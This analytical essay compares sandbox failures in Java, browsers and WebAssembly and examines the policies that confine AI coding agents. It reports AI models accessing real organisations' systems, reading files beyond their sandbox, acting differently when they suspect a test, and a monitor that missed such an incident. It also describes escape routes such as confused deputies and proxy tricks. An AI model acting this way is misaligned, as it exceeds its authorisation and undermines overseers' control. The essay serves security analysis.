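
Verifying every change to Cranelift's rules would probably not have caught the three later Cranelift flaws. They seem to come from how the compiler numbers values and calculates jump distances, not from how it chooses instructions. A checker like VeriWasm could in principle catch such errors because it examines the finished machine code.

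Neither method would have helped with the WASI flaws. *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21* (Hickey, 2026) announced the fix for the first one in the table. A host could give a guest permission to modify a directory but only read the files in it. When the guest asked to open a file and erase its contents, Wasmtime allowed the request because it didn't count this as writing. The developers fixed the flaw with one line of code. The guest had made an ordinary request through the host interface, and correctly compiled code would have done the same.

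## Where escapes began in Java, browsers and WebAssembly

Wasmtime's guests could escape through compiler errors and through host functions that failed to apply the host's restrictions. Just over half of the 61 Java exploits used internal classes of Java's own library, and most serious flaws in Chromium have been memory errors. The published counts can't show whether faulty implementations cause more sandbox failures than bad policies do, mainly because damage that a policy allows doesn't get a vulnerability number.

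### Memory errors in Chromium

In 2020, Chromium's developers analysed 912 flaws of high or critical severity that had affected the browser's stable version since 2015. Chromium's *Memory safety* reports that about 70% were memory errors, caused by mistakes with pointers in C or C++. Half of these were use-after-free errors, in which a program releases a piece of memory but later uses it anyway. If an attacker has put other data there in the meantime, the program may act on that data.

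Chromium's developers found these errors throughout the code and relied on sandboxes to contain them, but they thought this approach was reaching its limits. Every extra process uses memory, which makes Android close background apps and tabs more often. Some processes also handle data from many sites at once. The network service, a large C++ component, parses complicated input from any server on the internet, so a flaw there counts as critical. A separate network service for each site would limit the damage but would require far more processes.

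The developers therefore decided to focus on removing memory errors from the code, for instance by restricting how programmers use C++ or switching to safer languages such as Rust. Google's *An update on memory safety in Chrome* (2021) repeated that sandboxing, Site Isolation and fuzzing were no longer enough on their own to stop real attacks.

The 70% figure counts bugs by the kind of mistake, regardless of where they occur. It includes both a use-after-free error in a renderer, which gives the attacker control of one confined process, and the same error in the network service, which can expose data from many sites.

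### Getting out of the renderer

An attacker usually needs one flaw to control a modern browser's renderer and at least one more to escape it and take over the computer. Google's yearly reports on zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is publicly available, give some idea of what real attackers use.

In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days in 2025. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of them, a historical low, and operating systems for 44%. The researchers take the low browser share as a sign that browser makers' defences work, but they also think attackers have become better at hiding, which would lower the count. Memory errors made up about 35% of the 90. That figure covers all kinds of products, including office software and network equipment, so it can't be compared directly with Chromium's 70%.

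None of the browser sandbox escapes that the researchers identified in 2025 used a general flaw in the sandbox itself. Attackers went through parts of the operating system or the graphics hardware instead:

- On Windows, a compromised renderer manipulated the messages between Chrome's processes so that they carried the number −2 as a handle, which normally identifies an open resource. Windows interprets −2 as whichever thread is using it. Chrome didn't check for this value, and the renderer obtained handles that let it run code in more privileged processes.
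- On Android, a compromised renderer sent data inside a notification. A system service with high privileges unpacked the data, and a use-after-free error let the attacker run code in that service.
- On phones with Qualcomm or Mali graphics chips, certain sequences of drawing commands caused memory errors in the chip's driver library. Web pages can issue such commands through WebGL, a set of graphics functions.
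- On Apple devices, the browser's graphics layer passed on the wrong size for a block of memory, which caused an error in Apple's graphics driver.

One attack on phones with Qualcomm chips combined three flaws, one each in Chrome's renderer, the graphics library and the phone's kernel driver. The browser's trusted computing base therefore included code that Google had not written. Google dealt with the flaw affecting Mali graphics chips by making its graphics layer reject the dangerous sequence of commands.

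### Searching Firefox and Chrome with language models

Attackers need only a few flaws, so the ones they use show little about how many others exist. In 2026, browser makers began to find far more of them with language models. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how its engineers used that Anthropic model to search for flaws. They ran many copies of the search system in parallel, each checking one file on a temporary virtual machine. The model had to write and run a test for every suspected flaw, which eliminated most of the false alarms that had made earlier attempts impractical.

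Fuzzers seldom find flaws that cross the process boundary. To look for them, the engineers let the model change Firefox's source code, as long as the changed code ran only in the sandboxed process that displays pages. The changed process then behaved like one an attacker had already taken over, and the model tried to get from there into the privileged parent process.

The model found 271 of the security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Across all its releases, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla has published twelve of the reports.

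| Where the flaw was | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that processes pages and scripts | 6 | A table with more than 65,535 rows overflows a 16-bit field |
| Parent process, attacked from a compromised page process | 4 | A special numeric value passes for a reference to an object |
| Parent process, attacked from the network | 1 | A hostile domain name server makes the process read past the end of a buffer |
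| RLBox, which confines outside libraries within a process | 1 | A check on values copied out of the sandbox has a gap |

Mozilla calls its selection somewhat arbitrary, so the table can't show how common each type is. It does show that failures at the process boundary are a separate problem from errors in the code that displays pages. Extensive fuzzing had missed one of the six flaws in that code, a compiler error affecting WebAssembly's new garbage-collected objects.

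Mozilla gives a high rating to bugs with certain symptoms, such as a use-after-free error, and usually doesn't try to build an exploit, so the rating doesn't mean that anyone has a working attack. Most of these bugs would also need to be combined with others to compromise Firefox.

Researchers had previously escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering the prototypes of JavaScript objects in the parent process. Mozilla responded by freezing those prototypes by default, as Hardened JavaScript does with built-in objects. The logs recorded many failed attempts by the model to use this route. Mozilla's change blocked a whole type of attack, whereas Oracle had added checks to Java's library one method at a time.

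Google had a similar experience with Chrome. In early 2026 its security team built a system around its Gemini model to search for security bugs, according to the company's *Chrome stronger with every update*. Versions 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined, and by late July the year's total had passed 1,800, according to SecurityWeek. One discovery was a sandbox escape that had been in the code for more than 13 years, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026). It was therefore there before Chrome turned on Site Isolation, and years of fuzzing and outside review had missed it.

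Researchers were still finding flaws in Chrome in autumn. In October, Google paid a record $250,000 bounty to the security company XBOW, whose researchers had used an OpenAI model to build a complete exploit chain for Chrome in six days, according to *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit* (Cubbins, 2026). In November, Chrome 158 fixed another 204 security issues, six of them critical, according to *Chrome patches six critical flaws, two found with AI's help* (Arntz, 2026).

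### Bugs in WebAssembly runtimes

The broadest WebAssembly study, *Characterizing and Detecting WebAssembly Runtime Bugs*, covers ordinary bugs. It used 903 reports collected from GitHub in May 2022 and identified 311 bugs that affected how runtimes execute modules. Of these, 179 were in Wasmer, 94 in Wasmtime and 38 in WebAssembly Micro Runtime (WAMR), a small runtime written in C. Two researchers sorted the bugs into 31 categories, and their independent judgements agreed closely.

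| Component | Bugs | Share | A common problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime environment, which loads modules, manages memory and calls host functions | 120 | 38.6% | Memory management (19 bugs) |
| Compilation to machine code | 119 | 38.3% | Incorrect code (28) |
| WASI functions | 54 | 17.4% | File operations (15) |
| Auxiliary tools | 18 | 5.8% | Various |

The researchers then wrote tests modelled on these bugs and ran them on five runtimes, including two that the original collection had not covered. They found 53 more bugs, which suggests that different teams make similar mistakes. Developers had confirmed 14 of the new bugs when the paper appeared.

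Few of the 311 bugs may have threatened the sandbox. One user, for example, complained that a program in Wasmer couldn't rename a file. In October 2026, stack.watch listed a Wasmtime bug that, on macOS and FreeBSD, let a guest use the rename function to move the host's directories into its own and then read or change their contents. Ordinary users complain when a function doesn't do what they need, but they have no reason to notice when it allows too much, so a collection of their complaints will contain few escapes.

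Security advisories are more direct evidence of where escapes begin, but they depend on where people search for flaws. In April 2026, language models found 11 flaws in Wasmtime, six of them in the compilers, where the agents had concentrated their search. Between then and 13 November, stack.watch listed 46 more Wasmtime flaws. Judging by their short descriptions, 20 were in WASI functions, four in the compiler and 22 in the rest of the runtime. The compiler's share fell from more than half to less than a tenth, probably more because people searched elsewhere than because the compiler improved.

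About half of the 46 flaws could only crash the host or exhaust its resources. Of the 20 flaws in WASI functions, 11 had more serious effects. Several let a guest bypass the host's restrictions on files or network connections, and one gave the guest a few bytes of leftover host memory for each file in a directory listing.

Anthropic's *ANT-2026-P7DSVPH6 · bytecodealliance/wasm-micro-runtime* (2026) describes a critical flaw in WAMR's implementation of the same interface. The flaw was in `poll_oneoff`, a WASI function that lets a guest wait for several events at once. WAMR set aside 16 bytes of memory for the operation but wrote eight bytes past the end. A valid 116-byte module could trigger the error every time.

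Wasmtime, which is written mostly in Rust, also had a flaw in its handling of `poll_oneoff`. A guest could request so many events that the host spent a long time processing them, regardless of the limits on the guest's computing time. The language of the trusted code seems to influence the kind of flaw that attackers find, even when the flaw is in the same place. This contrast involves only one function, but it fits the larger pattern. Java's library was mostly in a memory-safe language, and attackers often exploited its authority instead of corrupting its memory. Browsers contain millions of lines of C++, where memory errors are common.

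### Comparing the three records

The table sorts the evidence by the four places where confinement can fail. An exploit that uses several weaknesses can appear in more than one row.

| Where confinement failed | Java | Browsers | WebAssembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy granted too much | Most of the few applications that enabled the Security Manager granted all permissions (maintainers' estimate) | 94.72% of distinct Content Security Policies gave no protection against injected scripts | Lehmann and colleagues' three attacks misused functions that the host had supplied |
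| Trusted code behind the host interface acted for the guest | 22 of 61 exploits used confused deputies | The 2025 escapes in Charrier and colleagues' report; 4 of Mozilla's 12 published reports | 20 of 46 Wasmtime flaws listed after 9 April 2026 |
| The verifier, compiler or runtime enforced the policy wrongly | 9 of 61 exploits used serialization or type confusion | Compiler errors in V8 and Firefox (no share available) | 6 of 11 Wasmtime flaws found in April 2026; 26 of 46 listed later |
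| Hardware or surroundings broke an assumption | Attackers manipulated the domain name system to get applets past a firewall | Spectre | Spectre (no count of escapes) |

Some entries could go in a different row. A graphics driver, for example, is trusted code that acts on a web page's requests, but it is also part of the browser's surroundings. Chromium's 70% figure has no row of its own because memory errors occur in several places. Memory corruption can start behind the script's host interface, when a script calls a function that changes the page and triggers a use-after-free error, or in the enforcement mechanism, when the just-in-time compiler omits a check.

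It is therefore hard to estimate how much the compiler contributes to browser escapes. Wang, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical study on bugs in JavaScript engines*, examined 19,019 bug reports for V8 and two other engines and found the compiler among the components with the most bugs. But their sample, like the 311 WebAssembly bugs, includes errors of every kind, not only those that allow escapes.

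### Why so few escapes come from the policy

Only actions the policy forbids count as escapes, so the claim that escapes seldom come from the policy is true almost by definition and is not evidence that the policies were good.

Vulnerability lists can leave out design and configuration mistakes that help an attack succeed. In Lehmann and colleagues' image converter, the known flaw in libpng had a vulnerability number, but the decision to give the converter `document.write`, which turned a malicious image into a running script, did not. Similarly, when an attacker injects a script into a site with a useless Content Security Policy, a security researcher will normally record a cross-site scripting flaw in the site rather than a weakness in its policy. Weichselbaum's team had to collect and test the policies to learn how bad they were.

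The evidence includes no comparable survey for Java or WebAssembly. For Java it includes only the maintainers' estimate, and the study of 4,606 WebAssembly modules counted their imports without checking whether the modules needed them. The first row of the table is therefore the least complete, although its one large survey found a failure rate above 90%.

"Implementation" is also too broad a term for the other failures. The flaw that let Wasmtime guests empty read-only files was a programming mistake. Java's shortcuts in caller-sensitive methods, by contrast, were deliberate, and the fault was in the rule for deciding whose permissions counted. An applet could exploit them even if the policy file was sound and no single line of code was wrong.

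Charrier and colleagues argue that design flaws in business equipment are harder for vendors to detect because the software behaves as its designers intended. If this also holds for sandboxes, developers will miss design flaws more often than memory errors, which fuzzers can detect from crashes. The counts would then overstate how dominant coding mistakes are.

### Exploits, advisories and attacks

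The Java figures come from published exploits, most of them written by one research firm. The Wasmtime figures come from advisories, which cover any flaw that the developers considered a security problem, including simple crashes. Google's zero-day figures come from detected attacks. Attackers choose whatever takes the least effort and works on their targets, so a component missing from Google's figures may be well defended, or attackers may not have needed to exploit it.

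Organizations also count flaws differently. In Firefox 150, Mozilla used three vulnerability identifiers to cover 316 bugs found by its own staff, and one of the three covered 154. Mozilla notes that some browser makers don't assign identifiers to such bugs. In Google's count of zero-days, a single attack that chains flaws together can add three or more to the total. Charrier and colleagues partly attribute the rise in flaws exploited on phones, from nine in 2024 to 15 in 2025, to such chains.

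None of these sources reports both how many hostile programs ran in a sandbox and how many escaped, so we can't estimate from them how likely a sandbox is to fail. Chrome's developers fixed 1,072 flaws in two versions, while stack.watch listed 62 for Wasmtime in more than ten months, but Chrome is a much larger program with many more users and attackers. Firefox's monthly fixes increased more than tenfold between 2025 and April 2026, but most of the bugs were already there, some for 15 or 20 years, and fixing them made the browser safer.

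## How sandboxes for AI agents state what code may do

Sandboxes for AI agents mostly rely on the operating system or a browser engine for enforcement, so they share its flaws. The companies that build the agents add the policy: which files and hosts the agent's code may reach, who may change those limits, and when the agent must stop and ask. These policies are far shorter than a typical Java policy file would have been, partly because they allow much more.

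### Claude Code, Codex and Code Mode

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that edit files and run shell commands, which programmers type to start other programs. On macOS, both agents confine these commands with the built-in Seatbelt framework. On Linux, they use bubblewrap, a tool that gives a program a restricted view of the computer. The defaults below come from Anthropic's guide to the Claude Code sandbox, as of October 2026, and from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June.

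| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On |
| Reading files | The whole computer, except certain denied directories | Allowed without asking |
| Writing files | The working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added | The working directory and temporary directories |
| Network | No domains allowed at first | Off |
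| The user has to approve | Connections to new domains, and retries of blocked commands outside the sandbox | Edits outside the working directory, and commands that need the network |

Both sandboxes let the agent run almost any program instead of starting from a list of permitted ones. The limits also apply to every process that program starts. A library therefore has the same permissions as the script that uses it, as in a container.

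Claude Code's reading rule is the most permissive entry in the table. It lets Claude read files that hold passwords and login keys, and Anthropic provides no built-in list of credentials to protect, so users have to name each file themselves. A narrower default would probably break many compilers and test tools, which read files all over the disk. The University of Vermont tells its staff and students that the most common mistake is believing the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

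Claude Code's sandbox also covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and add-on programs may run with the user's full access. If a user bars sandboxed commands from reading a file, the built-in reading tool can still open it unless another rule forbids that too. The user therefore has to configure two checkers to meet Anderson's first requirement, that a system always invoke its checker.

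If the sandbox can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands unsandboxed. An administrator can make it exit instead. When Java's maintainers disabled the Security Manager, they faced a similar choice and made its direct permission checks refuse everything.

Cloudflare, which runs other companies' programs on its servers, introduced a different design called Code Mode in September 2025. A model writes a short program, and Cloudflare runs it in an isolate, a separate compartment of the V8 JavaScript engine that starts within milliseconds. The program can't open network connections of its own. It can call only the functions that the agent's developer has passed to it, each representing a tool such as a calendar or a database. The host keeps the access keys and adds them to outgoing requests, so the program never sees them. The developer widens the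 policy by passing in another function, much as a WebAssembly host grants imports, and also decides whether users have to approve any calls.

### Who may widen the policy

Claude Code combines settings from files that belong to the organisation's administrator, the user and the project that the agent is working on. For lists such as the writable directories, it merges the entries from all the files, so a developer can add to an administrator's list unless the administrator has locked it.

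The project's file is the riskiest, because a stranger may have written it. Unless an administrator requires the sandbox, a downloaded project can loosen some of the sandbox's restrictions, for example by listing commands to run outside it. Those commands still go through the normal permission rules. A project can't switch off the file restrictions altogether, and since version 2.1.285 it can't re-enable unsandboxed retries that the user has disabled.

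Maass calls a sandbox "defenseless" if the code inside it can edit the policy. Claude Code and Codex guard against this by protecting certain files in directories where the agent may otherwise write. Claude Code blocks changes to its own settings, to the files that run when a shell starts, and to hooks, the scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically. Codex makes its configuration folder and Git's folder read-only.

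Exceptions can undo these protections. Suppose a user lets `docker compose` run outside the sandbox because Docker, a program for running containers, doesn't work inside it. The command takes its instructions from a project file that the agent can edit. The agent could write instructions inside the sandbox and have Docker carry them out with the user's full access, which makes Docker a confused deputy. Similarly, a rule that lets the agent use the download program `curl` without asking also approves a retry of that command outside the sandbox.

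OpenAI's settings for Codex are simpler but let users remove more of the restrictions. OpenAI describes a read-only mode, a default mode that also allows writing in the working directory, and a "danger-full-access" mode that removes the file and network limits. Administrators can restrict which modes users may choose. OpenAI permits only the first two modes in its own use of Codex. Its network policy there allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

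Even a list of domains needs rules for how to read it. In Codex, `*.example.com` covers `api.example.com` but not `example.com` itself, `**.example.com` covers both, and a prohibition always overrides a permission. Codex also looks up each name and blocks it if it resolves to a private address, which guards against the trick that got Dean and colleagues' applet past a firewall. OpenAI acknowledges that this check reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. Until version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy (the program that relays the sandbox's connections) connected to whatever address an allowed name resolved to. It now refuses names that resolve only to the user's own machine or to certain other local addresses.

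### When the agent has to ask

Claude Code asks users to approve some commands before it runs them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced these prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The figure doesn't measure whether users made better decisions about the remaining prompts. It also comes from the company that sells the product, whose employees may work differently from other users.

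One setting reduces prompts by letting a command run without asking the user as long as it stays inside the sandbox. When a command needs a new domain, the user can allow it for the rest of the session or for all future sessions. Codex works similarly, and users can turn its prompts off entirely while keeping the sandbox. Codex always asks before using a connected application's tool if the tool declares that its action is destructive.

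A prompt to approve a domain shows the user where a command will connect but little about what it will send. Someone who recognises a reputable service will reasonably approve it, and the approval covers every later message to that service. ActiveX's signatures had a similar weakness, because they identified the publisher of the code but not what the code would do.

Both companies now let a second model make some of these decisions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setup in which the main agent keeps the same file and network limits, and a reviewer agent decides whether to approve its requests to exceed them. The reviewer checks for attempts to steal data, search for credentials, permanently weaken security or destroy things. It refuses requests that pose a critical risk, and if the review fails for technical reasons, the action doesn't go ahead. It reviews only actions that already need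 approval, so it doesn't check for harm that an agent can do within the sandbox. Claude Code's "auto mode" similarly uses a classifier, a separate model that judges whether an action is safe.

### One task in three notations

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to read `sales.csv`, fetch exchange rates from one service and write a report. The project folder also contains the shop's source code, and the owner's login keys are elsewhere on the disk. The agent writes a short program for the task. A Java-style policy for it would need three permissions:

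```
grant codeBase "file:/home/ana/shop/report.jar" {
    permission java.io.FilePermission "/home/ana/shop/sales.csv", "read";
    permission java.io.FilePermission "/home/ana/shop/report.md", "write";
    permission java.net.SocketPermission "rates.example.com:443", "connect";
};
```

Current versions of Java can't enforce this policy, but the notation is still useful for comparison. A real program's policy might need more lines to cover its libraries.

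In Claude Code, the owner could turn on the sandbox and allow one host:

```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "network": { "allowedDomains": ["rates.example.com"] }
  }
}
```

Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false stops the agent from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox. The file permissions don't appear because the defaults supply them.

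A WebAssembly host could instead offer functions made for this task, written here in the notation of the component model:

```
world sales-report {
  enum currency { eur, gbp, jpy, usd }
  import read-sales: func() -> string;
  import get-rate: func(code: currency) -> f64;
  import write-report: func(text: string);
  export run: func();
}
```

The program can name one of four currencies and gets a number back. It never handles a file name or a web address.

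| Notation | What it grants | Harm it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Java-style permissions | Reading one file, writing another, connecting to one host on one port | Sending all of `sales.csv` to the rate service; writing a false report |
| Host allowlist with Claude Code's defaults | Reading almost any file, writing nearly anywhere in the project, connecting to one host on any port | The same, plus sending the login keys to the rate service and damaging the source code or `sales.csv` |
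| WebAssembly-style imports | Calling three functions | Passing on a little data through the choice of currencies; writing a false report |

All three let the program do its job, and all three let some data leave through the service the task requires. The first two let the program put the whole sales file into a request. A permission to connect doesn't restrict what the connection carries, and by default Claude Code's proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic.

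The WebAssembly version leaks much more slowly. If `get-rate` contacts the service at each call, the program can encode data in the order in which it requests currencies. Four currencies give two bits per call, so 27 calls are enough to send a 16-digit card number to anyone who can see the service's records. The host can prevent this leak by fetching all four rates before the program starts. The program then can't affect what the service receives, which for this one connection is what Saltzer and Schroeder called confinement.

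How much a leak matters depends on who can read the leaked data. To read data sent to the rate service, a stranger would have to control the service or break into it, but anyone can open an account on a site such as GitHub, which stores source code, and receive data there. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Code documentation said that sandboxed code "cannot exfiltrate data to attacker-controlled servers". The current guide warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can let data out. It adds that code may be able to reach hosts outside the list by giving the proxy an allowed hostname and then requesting a different site from the server behind that name.

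In the Claude Code version, the owner could protect the login keys by blocking access to everything in the home directory except the project. If the rate service requires an access key, Claude Code can give the program a placeholder and have the proxy insert the real key into requests to that service. The program then can't steal the key but can still use it for anything the service allows.

None of the three notations can express a rule that the report must be true. The report can also leak data later. If the program adds an image whose web address contains sales figures, some document viewers will contact that address as soon as the owner opens the file.

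The WebAssembly version had the narrowest specification and took the most work. Somebody had to write three functions for it, and those functions run with the host's authority, while the Java policy and the allowlist use general terms that suit thousands of programs. The effort is reasonable for a report that the shop needs every week, but the owner is more likely to accept the defaults for a task the agent does only once.

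### What agents did when a boundary was open

These permitted harms matter only if agents or attackers carry them out, as agents did in several tests in 2026. In a September assessment, Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The company had disclosed the first three in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and found the fourth in August.

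In all four, the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. An outside partner had built the exercises, and a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet. The ban on internet access was stated only in the prompt, and no mechanism enforced it. The instructions also did not say which systems the model was allowed to attack.

One model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed this was part of the exercise, because the name matched and it could reach the company from the exercise network. It treated whatever the sandbox let it reach as permitted. When the researchers reran parts of the exercise with hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. More worryingly, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite considerable evidence to the contrary, and stopped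 only when the researchers gave it unambiguous evidence in a rerun.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but that it is only one of several necessary layers. It also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. The company had switched off the usual safeguards for these tests. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

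Isolation would not have helped in the same way in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, because the institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also distinguishes a connection left open by mistake from one that the testers had granted. The mistake was a failure to enforce the policy, while the harm in the institute's test was permitted, at least by the network rules. The institute no longer gives models internet access as standard in such tests.

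Newer models cross weakly enforced sandbox boundaries less often. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement in the model, but a boundary that fails 3.1% of the time is still a poor one, because the chance of at least one crossing in 22 independent scenarios of this kind would be about 50%.

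The lower rate may also make the newer model look better than it is, if it behaves better when it suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. The audits were separate from the sandbox scenarios, and Anthropic said little about whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse.

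An agent can also find flaws in a working sandbox on its own. Anthropic reports that an external tester saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a vulnerability to read files outside its sandbox. The company rated the incident as low severity.

### Whether a virtual machine is enough

Giving the agent its own computer removes some of this complexity. The shop owner could start a virtual machine, copy in only `sales.csv`, copy out the report and delete the machine. She wouldn't need rules about login keys or source code, because the machine wouldn't contain any. The boundary would also cover all the agent's tools, while Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Anthropic's guide recommends a container or virtual machine to users who want every tool covered.

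OpenAI's online version of Codex works in much the same way, using containers. It first installs the software the task needs, with access to the network and any secret keys the setup requires. It then removes the keys and, by default, disconnects the network before the agent starts work. This leaves little for the agent to misuse, so it needs few detailed permissions.

This works well for files, but the sales report also needs exchange rates. Once the owner connects the machine to the internet, somebody has to decide which hosts the agent may contact, so an allowlist is needed again, this time as a firewall rule. The boundary protects the rest of the owner's computer, but OpenAI warns that if Codex has full access inside a development container, a malicious project can steal anything in that container, including Codex's own credentials.

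Accounts are a similar problem. In Christodorescu and colleagues' example, an agent that has to comment on one GitLab issue needs a login that may also let it delete a project. GitLab's server receives the same login whether the request comes from a virtual machine or the owner's desktop. Only a narrower login, or a host function that posts one comment, would restrict the agent.

Virtual machines and other isolated environments can also fail. Anthropic's July report mentions that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment. No such escape was necessary in Anthropic's own incidents because the connection was already open.

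A virtual machine therefore replaces most detailed file rules if the owner copies in only what the task needs, but not if the owner copies in the whole home directory for convenience. In either case, the owner still needs rules about destinations and accounts, which are the source of the remaining harm in the sales example.

### Policies that a model writes for each task

Java's policies failed largely because developers had to work out and write down every permission. A language model can draft such a list in seconds. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts an agent's tool calls with rules about the tool and its arguments. People can write the rules, or a model can derive them from the user's request and update them as the task proceeds. For the sales report, the rules could let the writing tool write only to `report.md` and the download tool contact only the rate service. An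 ordinary program enforces the rules, so a model that doesn't follow its instructions still can't make a forbidden call.

Claude Code has since adopted a limited form of this in its auto mode. The agent lists the hosts that each command needs, and the classifier reviews the list together with the command. An approved list applies only to that command and only while it runs. If the command tries another host, Claude Code refuses the connection and names the host, and the agent can resubmit the command with a longer list. Java's developers went through the same cycle of failure and correction by hand.

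Generating a policy for each task also avoids the problem that Inoue and Forrest's dynamic sandboxing had with yearly backups. A policy for today's sales report doesn't have to allow for rare events, and it can be much smaller than one that covers everything the agent might ever do.

The main objection is that an attacker may influence the policy through what the model reads before writing it. If the model reads only the owner's request, a malicious file can't affect the policy. But the owner asked for exchange rates without naming a service, so the model may look for an address in the project's documentation. If an attacker has put a hostile address there, the model can write a policy that allows access only to that address. Updating the policy during the task carries the same risk, because by then the agent has read more untrusted text.

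A second model can check the list, but it can also make mistakes. Anthropic tested its safeguards on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its auto mode classifiers would have blocked two of them. Another monitor, which reads the model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Three cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the Mythos 5 incident shows that a reviewer can make the same error it is supposed to catch.

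Fixed limits can contain some of these errors. In Claude Code, a generated list can't allow hosts that the user has prohibited, and an administrator can lock the allowlist so that the agent can't extend it. Locking the allowlist brings back some of the old work, since somebody then has to maintain it.

Generated policies therefore seem likely to remove much of the work that discouraged Java's developers, and they make narrow, temporary permissions practical. But they don't make the policy language more expressive. Even if the model's policy allows only the right rate service, the program can still send the sales file to that service. To prevent that, the model would have to propose something like the host function that accepts only a currency, and someone would have to check that function before it runs with the owner's authority.
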